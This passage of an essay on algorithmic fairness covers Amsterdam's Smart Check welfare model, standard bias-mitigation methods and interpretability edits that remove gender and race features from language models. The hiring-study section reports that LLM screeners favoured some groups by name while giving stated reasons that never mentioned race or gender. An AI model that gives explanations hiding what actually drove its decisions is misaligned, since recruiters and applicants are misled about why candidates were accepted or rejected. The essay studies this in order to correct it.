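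The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model apparently did better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance conflict, and Lighthouse's is easier to check because Lighthouse published the aggregate data. Both accounts could be right about bias. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more often, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so chance could explain it.

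The project team wanted about 12 more months of testing. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights researcher who advised the city, wanted the project to end. He argued that equalising results by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off, and that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify the risk. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

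Stopping the model was defensible because it had failed in its main purpose, reducing investigations. Discrimination was a weaker reason for stopping it, because the city went back to caseworkers whose own errors had fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, as the model's had in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

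Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in 2024. On the advisory board that now covers welfare, clients or their representatives hold at least six of up to twelve seats, according to the Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). These seats guarantee clients a hearing, which the old council also had. The guarantee would mean more if the city had to publish a reply whenever it rejected the board's advice.

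### Contents of a usable record

Amsterdam published a description of Smart Check in its Algorithm Register, under the title *Researchworthiness*. The entry gives the model's purpose, data sources, human checks and impact assessments. As last edited in September 2025, it marks the model as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects cases better than staff. It omits the pilot results and the reason for stopping. An official in another city who relied on the entry might well copy the model.

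A record that others could use would have six parts. For Smart Check, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | On applications from April 2021 to March 2022, the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones |
| Standard | Each group should have the same share of applicants wrongly flagged, because needless investigations cause distress; the city considered and rejected equal accuracy of flags |
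| Evidence | Results for caseworkers, both versions of the model and the pilot, with intervals, including groups that nobody tried to correct for |
| Dissent | The Participation Council called the project disproportionate; de Zwart warned about migrant women; the project team wanted another year |
| Person responsible | Rutger Groot Wassink, with the date of the decision |
| Events that reopen it | A gap above a stated size, a rise in investigations, a new purpose, a change in the law, or new evidence about caseworkers |

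The last part matters because approval before use can only be provisional. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can really establish discrimination only once it has occurred, and Smart Check passed its tests before it failed in the pilot. The person responsible should set the triggers before anyone knows whom they will reflect badly on. Someone also has to collect the data that shows whether a trigger has been met. Investigating a random sample of people alongside those the model selects, as El Aazani and colleagues recommend, gives a city data on people it doesn't already suspect.

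Existing documentation requirements cover parts of such a record. New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU's AI Act provides for a register of high-risk systems. Dutch administrative law and EU data-protection law also require cities to explain their decisions. The Rotterdam committee thought the city's model failed this requirement because it combined the votes of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, which no recipient could sensibly dispute. A recipient can dispute a letter that gives age and living with a housemate as the reasons for an investigation. But to challenge the use of age, the recipient needs to know why the city considers it a fair reason and who decided that.

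## What standard mitigation methods assume about fairness

Once someone has decided that a bias is unwanted, developers have to choose a *mitigation method*, a change to the system meant to reduce the bias. *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) sorts the standard methods by whether they change the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. Every method requires the developer to make a choice first, such as which attributes to delete or which rate to equalise. That choice assumes a view of fairness, which may differ from the view of the people who were supposed to decide.

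### Leaving out the protected attribute

The simplest method is to delete the column for sex or race and train the model on everything else. The developer only has to list the attributes to delete.

The two-track firm from the earlier example hired 52 of 100 men and 22 of 100 women, and most of the women had applied to the more selective track B. If the firm trains a model on those decisions without recording sex, the model can tell applicants apart only by track. It would then hire at the pooled rates of 58% in A and 16% in B:

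Men: 80 × 0.58 + 20 × 0.16 = 49.6

Women: 20 × 0.58 + 80 × 0.16 = 24.4

The gap shrinks from 30 points to 25.2. This satisfies formal equality within each track, but a firm that stops here accepts the track as a good reason to hire fewer women. It also accepts pooled rates that still reflect its past penalty against women.

Deletion achieves even less if proxies remain in the data. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these proxies *redundant encodings*. The whole 30-point gap could return if details on the firm's application forms, such as membership of a women's professional network, together identified every applicant's sex.

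### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting keeps every past case but changes how much each one counts in training. A common formula gives each case this weight:

weight(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y)

S is the person's sex and Y is the past decision. The numerator is how common a combination of sex and decision would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Half of the firm's applicants are women and the firm hired 37% of all applicants, so hired women would make up 18.5% of applicants if sex made no difference. They actually make up 11%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 18.5/11, or 1.68. Each hired man gets 0.71. After weighting, each sex has the equivalent of 37 hires per 100 applicants.

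A model trained on the weighted data will not necessarily select 37 men and 37 women. If track is its only input, it learns hiring rates of about 50% in A and 23% in B, and the gap between men and women is still about 16 points because most women apply to B.

The developer could instead calculate the weights separately within each track. Men and women in track A would then both have a weighted hiring rate of 58%, and men and women in track B would both have a rate of 16%. A model given only the track would reproduce the 25.2-point gap, as it would if the firm had deleted sex from the data. The seemingly technical choice between one set of weights and two therefore determines whether the track is treated as an explanatory variable.

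Software documentation may not tell developers which definition of fairness a mitigation method pursues. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) checked the online documentation for 20 mitigation methods in five toolkits. For the reweighting method in AIF360, a well-known open-source toolkit, it found no statement of which definition the method pursues or whether it guarantees a result. Two other methods in AIF360 also lacked a stated definition.

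The developer also has to specify which groups to balance. Correcting for one characteristic can widen the gap for another, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model.

### Training against an adversary

*Adversarial training* uses two models. The *predictor* performs the developer's task, such as estimating who should get an interview. The *adversary* learns to predict the protected attribute from the predictor's output. Training adjusts the predictor to make its predictions more accurate and the adversary's less accurate.

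In the version from Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, the predictor's internal weights change according to

∇L(predictor) − proj − α∇L(adversary)

Here L is a model's error, and ∇L is the direction in which a small change to the predictor's weights would raise that error fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. The first term therefore reduces the predictor's error, and the last increases the adversary's. The middle term, proj, is the part of the first term that lies along the adversary's gradient, and subtracting it stops the predictor from improving in a way that helps the adversary. The developer chooses α, which controls how strongly training pushes the adversary's error up.

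The developer also chooses what the adversary sees, and this determines which definition of fairness the predictor aims at. Let Ŷ be the model's decision, with 1 for "hire", and let Y be the outcome recorded in the data. *Demographic parity*, another name for statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | woman)

*Equalised odds* requires equal selection rates among people with the same recorded outcome:

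P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, woman), for y = 0 and y = 1

If the adversary sees only the predictor's decisions, Ŷ, it can use anything in them that reveals sex, so training pushes the predictor towards demographic parity. If the adversary also sees the recorded outcomes, Y, then Ŷ helps it only by revealing something about sex that Y doesn't, so training pushes the predictor towards equalised odds. A developer who gives the adversary Y has therefore accepted the recorded outcomes as a fair reason for decisions to differ between men and women.

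Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with simulated people who have a protected attribute *r*, equal to 0 or 1, and a test result *u*. Higher values of both go with a better outcome. Ordinary training gives a probability of roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ converts a sum into a number between 0 and 1. Adversarial training for demographic parity gives σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6).

| Two people with a test result of 1 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
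|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 67% | 77% |
| r = 1 | 80% | 65% |

The model still relies on the protected attribute. It now uses *r* to cancel the advantage that the group with r = 1 has in its test results, so two people with the same result still get different scores. A developer who thinks the method "removes" sex from a hiring model could end up with a model that treats individuals differently by sex, which is a legal risk as well as a moral choice.

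Adversarial training can also leave much of a bias in place. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to complete analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?" The top answer was "nurse" both before and after the adversarial training, though the other answers improved, from words like "nanny" and "maid" to "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". In a separate test, a model that predicted income from census data came within 1% of equalised odds. The proof that training satisfies the chosen definition of fairness requires the model and its adversary to settle into a stable state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most neural networks don't meet the proof's other assumptions.

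### Constraining the outcomes

A developer can also write the fairness measure directly into training, by asking for the most accurate model that keeps a group difference below a limit ε:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman)| ≤ ε

The developer has to specify the measure, the groups and ε. A smaller ε usually reduces accuracy, and Waller and colleagues observe that papers on mitigation methods seldom discuss whether the loss is acceptable.

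If the two-track firm sets ε to zero and still wants 74 hires, it must hire 37 men and 37 women. Deleting sex would have given it about 50 men and 24 women. The resulting 25.2-point gap in hiring rates is acceptable only if the track is a fair reason for worse prospects and the firm should have used the pooled rates. Equal rates are right only if the difference in where men and women applied should not affect how many of each the firm hires. Calculation alone is not enough to choose between these results, because someone has to find out whether recruiters steered women into B and then judge whether that matters.

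Requiring equal totals also permits very different hiring decisions. The firm could hire all 37 women into B and still satisfy the constraint, even if recruiters had wrongly steered many of them away from A. It could also drop the target of 74 and hire 22 men and 22 women, which closes the gap without helping any women. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that many current fairness measures allow it. The paper proposes setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead. This prevents the worst cases, but someone has to choose the minimum.

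Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity for two reasons. First, a firm could satisfy it by choosing qualified men and unqualified women, which might happen by accident if it had little data on women. Second, if the groups differ in the outcome, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts it perfectly. They think such a model can hardly be discriminatory, and it always satisfies equalised odds. This second argument is good if the outcome is who repaid a loan, but bad if it is whom a prejudiced manager hired, because a perfect model would then reproduce the manager's prejudice.

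### Setting a different cut-off for each group

Developers can leave a model unchanged and adjust how they turn its scores into decisions. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They count a person as having defaulted if that person left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, so it treats approving someone who defaults as 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as refusing someone who would not have defaulted.

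To achieve *equal opportunity*, a weaker form of equalised odds, the lender looks only at people who did not default. It then picks a cut-off for each racial group so that the same share of them would have qualified. Other rules give other cut-offs:

| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | The cut-off | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
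| Equalised odds | Approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approval rate among all applicants | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than their white or Asian counterparts. Demographic parity reversed the difference. Equalised odds required two cut-offs for each group and a lottery for applicants who scored between them. The scores predicted default best for white borrowers, but equalised odds stopped the lender from benefiting from that extra accuracy. This made it slightly harder for non-defaulters of every race to get a loan.

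Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity partly because of the incentives it creates. When scores are less accurate for a group, the lender bears the cost, and the lender, unlike the borrowers, can pay for better data. But under this rule, minority borrowers who will default can also get loans more easily, which may harm them.

The lender would have to use each applicant's race, and Waller and colleagues warn that using race to change results is usually unlawful in the UK. Title VII's ban on separate cut-offs would stop an American employer from doing the same. The lender would also need outcomes for everyone it scores, including the applicants it rejected.

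Even with perfect data, the statistics may not show whether a correction is fair. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical worlds. In one, the best score combines a person's financial record with race itself. In the other, the best score is simply income, which directly determines the chance of repayment but differs by race. Race, repayment and the scores have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Correcting for equalised odds removes an adjustment for race in the first world and adds one in the second, and an auditor who sees only those variables can't tell which has happened. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

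### Preserving or transforming bias

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness metric *bias-preserving* if a model that perfectly reproduced its training labels would always satisfy it, and *bias-transforming* if such a model might not.

Suppose the two-track firm trains a model on its past decisions, and the model reproduces every one of them, hiring the same 52 men and 22 women. The model satisfies equalised odds because it selects everyone labelled "hire" and nobody labelled "reject", but it fails demographic parity because the 30-point gap remains. Equalised odds is therefore bias-preserving, and demographic parity is bias-transforming. Wachter and colleagues apply this test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review. They classify 11 as bias-preserving and seven, including counterfactual fairness, as bias-transforming. The other two are bias-preserving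 only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected attribute.

Wachter and colleagues base their legal argument on the purpose of EU discrimination law, which they take to be substantive equality. On this view, the law aims to change practices that keep groups unequal as well as to stop new discrimination. An accurate model that satisfies a bias-preserving metric will tend to repeat the inequality in its training data, so a claimant could use the known history of inequality in, say, hiring to establish a preliminary case of indirect discrimination. The employer would then have to justify its practice as proportionate. Wachter and colleagues think this would be difficult because a bias-transforming metric would have been a less harmful option.

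"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" treats bias-preserving metrics as useful for finding errors and doesn't claim that they are unlawful. They may also be enough for decisions if the true outcome is known exactly, as with a biopsy result, or if the existing disparity has a legal justification. Otherwise, the paper recommends bias-transforming metrics in places whose law pursues substantive equality. It prefers a form of conditional parity and recommends that developers publish the explanatory variable they chose so that others can challenge it.

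The argument is persuasive about the danger of treating past decisions as neutral, but its legal reasoning is weaker. Wachter and colleagues admit that it is still unsettled what duties substantive equality imposes. A court would probably want evidence of what this employer's model did, in addition to the history of the industry. Even if another metric exists, a model built with it might not serve the employer's aim as well.

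*Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that the technical meaning of "transforming" is unclear. The two-track firm shows why this matters. The table lists conditional parity as bias-transforming, but if the firm conditions on track, it can hire at the pooled rates, satisfy the metric and keep a gap of 25.2 points. The firm then has to name the track as its justification for the gap, which is useful, but little changes for women. Wachter and colleagues recognise that developers may choose conditions that suit them.

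Their division is still in use. *Privilege Scores* (2025) accepts it but argues that developers of bias-transforming methods should state more explicitly what they are measuring and trying to change.

Other critics doubt that any metric can deliver substantive equality. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) emphasises that substantive equality concerns social hierarchies and institutions, and *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) says that it requires structural change. A lender that equalises approval rates does not change borrowers' wages, and Wachter and colleagues themselves accept that some of the new loans may do harm.

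### Predicting the wrong target

All the methods that use recorded outcomes depend on those outcomes measuring what the developer cares about. The best-known failure involves commercial software that American hospitals use to find patients with complex needs for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product using the 2013 to 2015 records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

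The software was supposed to find patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. It did that about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The score was therefore close to *calibrated*, meaning that people with the same score had the same average outcome whatever their race:

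E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, white]

The equation no longer holds when illness replaces cost. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The software scored Black patients too low for how sick they were because they cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues think Black patients received less care for several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and how doctors treated them.

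Calibration missed the problem because it is a bias-preserving metric. Demographic parity would have done worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so a comparison of selection rates would have suggested that the software favoured them. Equalising the rates would have removed some Black patients from the programme. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those above the cut-off rose to 46.5%. To find the bias, an auditor would first have had to decide that illness, not cost, should determine who gets help.

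Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the prediction target by training three new models in the same way but on different labels. They then looked at the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of top patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
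| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, without a fairness constraint or the use of race. Doctors' judgement had made much less difference. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The experiment used existing records, and the researchers and the manufacturer agreed to keep working on a better version for hospitals.

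The number of chronic conditions is not a neutral target either. Doctors can record only the illnesses they diagnose, so people who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are. Hospitals also assume that extra nursing would help the sickest patients most, which may not be true.

### What each method asks of the developer

| Method | Required input | Hidden judgement | Typical failure |
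|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Attributes to delete | People with the same remaining record should get the same result | Other inputs reveal the attribute |
| Reweighting | Groups, past outcomes and any variable to balance within | Whether that variable justifies a difference | Decisions stay unequal although the weighted data are balanced |
| Adversarial training | The attribute, and what the adversary sees | Whether recorded outcomes justify a difference | The model offsets scores by group without anyone noticing |
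| Outcome constraint | A measure, groups and a tolerance | Which rates should be equal | The gap closes because people do worse |
| Group-specific cut-offs | Each person's group, past outcomes and the cost of each error | Whether group membership may change someone's result | The different treatment is unlawful |
| New training label | A measurable target | What the decision is for | The new label has its own bias |

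## Removing features inside language models

Developers can also try to correct a trained language model by changing the numbers it computes as it processes a text. This might be more precise than reweighting training data or adjusting cut-offs if, for example, it stops a hiring model from using gender without affecting its other abilities. But removing a feature often changes more than the developer intended, and someone still has to decide which internal features the model should not use.

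### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called an *activation*. A single position in the list, known as a neuron, is usually hard to interpret, because the same neuron may respond to capital letters, digits and the ends of sentences. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of simpler patterns:

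x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + error

Here x is the activation, each v is a feature, each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error and the total size of the f values, so only a small share of the features is active at any moment. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as words about nursing.

Researchers *ablate* a feature, or switch it off, by setting its f to zero and running the rest of the model on the altered activation. Ablation leaves the error term unchanged, so any information about gender that the autoencoder did not capture stays in the model.

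### The biography experiment

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used ablation to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong lesson from its training data. They call their method SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. The experiment had five steps:

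1. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the activations of a small language model called Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women.
2. They estimated how much the classifier's error on these biographies would change if each feature were zero. This gave them 67 features that mattered.
3. They inspected each of the 67. They read passages of ordinary text in which the feature was most active, and checked which words became more or less likely when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to a person's profession.
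4. They ablated those 55.
5. As an optional extra, they retrained the final classifier on the same male professors and female nurses, with the 55 features still switched off.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Gender accuracy" in the table is how often the output matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as a guess of "man" and "nurse" as a guess of "woman". The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

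| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly sorted people by gender, and it got the profession wrong for about three quarters of its worst group. After ablation, its output revealed little about gender. Retraining could have restored the reliance on gender, because gender still predicted every label in the training set and some trace of it might have remained for the classifier to use. This did not happen, and the retrained classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data.

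The experiment depended on features that people could interpret. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable the most influential units in this task were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Autoencoder features averaged 81.5 and neurons averaged 36.0. Marks's team gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they couldn't tell which neurons to remove.

### Where the value judgement enters

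Judgment most obviously enters when an inspector decides which features to remove. One of the 55 ablated features was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. One of the features kept was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Few people would dispute either decision. A feature that responded to mentions of maternity wards would be harder to judge, because it would be evidence of nursing but also more common in women's biographies. The inspector would have to decide whether its relevance to the job outweighs its link with gender, which can't be determined from the activations.

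Marks and colleagues had already made a larger judgement before they examined the model, when they chose profession as the intended signal and gender as the unintended one. The training labels fit either choice, because the training set contained only male professors and female nurses, and a classifier that sorted purely by gender would have made no mistakes on it. A historian looking for the women in an archive could have used the same training set, counted the 87.4% gender accuracy as a success, and ablated the nursing features as unwanted.

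Marks and colleagues argue that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody intended it, not because it predicts badly. Of the usual grounds for calling a correlation spurious, they chose irrelevance to the task over failure to hold in new data. That is a sensible choice for a tool meant to identify people's professions. SHIFT also has an advantage over most mitigation methods because it produces a list of decisions about particular features, so a critic can point to a specific feature and argue that the inspector misjudged it.

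### Letting a program choose the features

Inspecting features by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tried two automated versions in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). They built them to compare the quality of autoencoders, not to correct models for real use.

In one version, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the human inspector. It reads passages in which a feature is active and scores the feature's connection to concepts such as "gender" and "nurse" from 0 to 4. The program then ablates influential features that have no connection to the desired concept. Agreement between the model's scores and human labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program's author decides in advance which concept to keep, and the model judges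 only what each feature is about.

The other version needs no inspector. A researcher trains a probe to predict gender, and the program ablates the features that contribute most to the probe's predictions. Each feature's contribution is

(v · P) × (average f for one gender − average f for the other)

where P is the probe's set of weights and v · P measures how far the feature pushes the probe towards one answer. Nobody asks whether a feature is also relevant to the job, so the hypothetical maternity-ward feature would go if it predicted gender well enough.

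Marks and colleagues compared ablating features chosen by human inspection with ablating features without judging their relevance. For the second method, they used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy, and ablated those. Profession accuracy was 88.5% with both methods, but accuracy for the worst group was 76.0% with inspection and only 62.9% without it. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have seen no benefit from the inspection.

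The automated method works equally well for removing profession features instead of gender features. When Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers on male professors and female nurses, the one based on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, but the one based on the larger model Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. Removing gender features would have corrected little in the Gemma classifier, so they removed profession features and measured how much better it recognised gender.

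| Model | Features removed | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Gender | 72% → 91% | 77% → 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Profession | 86% → 65% | 64% → 83% |

Both rows count as successful removals of a spurious correlation. Most people would say the first corrects a bias and the second makes a classifier worse, but that judgment is not part of the method.

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, has since adopted the probe-based version. It reports that the selected features matched the target concepts in human and automated checks. This is evidence that the "gender" features represent gender, but it doesn't show that a classifier should avoid using them.

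Benchmarks of this kind score a removal by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

The human-inspected experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ablated the 20 features most closely linked to gender and scored at most 0.066 on the same two professions, and less on three other pairs. The comparison isn't quite fair to automated selection, because Gadgil and colleagues removed fewer features, and from only one layer. Karvonen and colleagues raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90% with a single autoencoder of a newer design. Success seems to depend at least as much on the autoencoder and the number of features removed as on whether a person chooses them.

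### Hiring decisions under realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studies language models that decide whom to interview, a more realistic task than classifying biographies. It applies a technique related to the one used to remove gender from a biography classifier. Karvonen and Marks tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open models, Mistral Small 24B and three versions of Google's Gemma. Each model read real CVs from IT workers, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and answered yes or no to an interview.

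Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With short, simple prompts, these instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They report gaps of up to 12 percentage points as their main result, and up to 15 for some combinations of model, details and anti-bias instruction. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

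The effect of any one detail was hard to predict. Adding Meta's description of its culture produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in the three commercial models when they answered only yes or no. Asking for a short explanation before the answer eliminated the gaps, and adding an instruction to be highly selective brought them back. Karvonen and Marks also deleted the language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, the most obvious possible cause, but gaps of a similar size remained.

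Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no case in which a model mentioned race or gender as a reason for its decision. They looked most closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", and its stated reason was that twenty years of government IT work had given her transferable skills. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, and one stated reason was that he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

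A recruiter who saw only one of the applications would accept either explanation. Employers also cannot count on recruiters to overrule the model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with help from simulated models that had racial preferences. Even when the preference was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

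### Moving race and gender to a midpoint

Since instructions in the prompt were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' activations. Their method belongs to a family known as *concept erasure*, which removes information about a concept from a model's activations, often until no linear formula can recover it. They did not use a sparse autoencoder. They used a separate set of invented scenarios to find one direction for race and one for gender in each layer, in four steps:

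1. Average the activations for texts about each group, for example men (r₊) and women (r₋).
2. Divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation σ of each position in the activation, so that a few very large numbers don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u:

 u ∝ (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001)

3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

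 b = (r₊ · u + r₋ · u) / 2

4. While the model reads an application, move every activation v to the midpoint in both directions:

 v′ = v − Σ (v · u − b) u, summed over race and gender

Suppose texts about men average 3 along the gender direction and texts about women average 1. The edit moves both an application from Todd that measures 3.4 and one from Tamika that measures 0.8 to the midpoint, 2. The rest of each activation stays the same, apart from a small change if the race and gender directions overlap. This is called *affine* editing because it shifts activations to a chosen value instead of zero. In early trials, plain zeroing worked for some models but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers, possibly because their activations are almost never zero in that direction.

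The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked with companies and CVs that were not used to find the directions. The side effects varied by model. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last two columns give the share of candidates accepted under realistic prompts.

| Model | Change in MMLU score | Accepted before | Accepted after |
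|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 points | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 points | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 points | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 points | 53.5% | 67.0% |

With simple prompts, where the models had shown little bias, the edit changed acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes under realistic prompts mainly to the correction of the bias, but that may not fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would have closed this model's 12-point gaps by race and by gender and increased its average acceptance rate by about 12 points. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit may also have made the model more lenient for reasons unrelated to the gaps. An employer who adopted the edit would unintentionally interview a quarter more people.

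### What the edit assumes about hiring

A developer who gives every candidate the same value on the race and gender directions has decided that neither race nor gender should affect who gets an interview. This principle is called formal equality, and the instructions in the prompts make it explicit. One prohibits both discrimination against historically disadvantaged groups and "positive discrimination" in their favour. According to another, favouring candidates of any race replaces one kind of bias with another.

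*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applies the same standard to a wider range of models. Among the 14 it tested, GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, called back white-sounding names 2.12 points more often than Black-sounding ones and men 1.92 points more often than women. Later models showed either no significant gap or the reverse, by up to 3.01 points for Black names and 5.80 for women. The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap on either. The study condemns both directions, because a screener that systematically favours one group fails to treat people equally. (Its prompts gave the job title and the firm's name but no description of the company's culture, so the result for GPT-5.4-mini might not survive the kind of detail that Karvonen and Marks added.)

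A defender of substantive equality may think that bias against Black applicants is worse than bias in their favour. If employers still undervalue Black applicants, a modest preference for them at the screening stage might offset some of that disadvantage. But this is a poor defence of the preference that Karvonen and Marks found. No employer chose it, and its size depended partly on whether the model had to explain its decision. It also favoured anyone whose name suggested they were Black, whether or not that person had faced any disadvantage. An employer who believes in corrective preferences, and may lawfully use them, should adopt one openly and decide how large it should be. Both views of equality can therefore support removing the accidental preference, although they disagree about what should replace it.

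The direction of the gap also depends on which output a researcher measures and for whom. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV, and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. In some models, her recommended pay was about 89 cents for each dollar of his. An edit that equalised interview rates could leave the pay gap unchanged or widen it.

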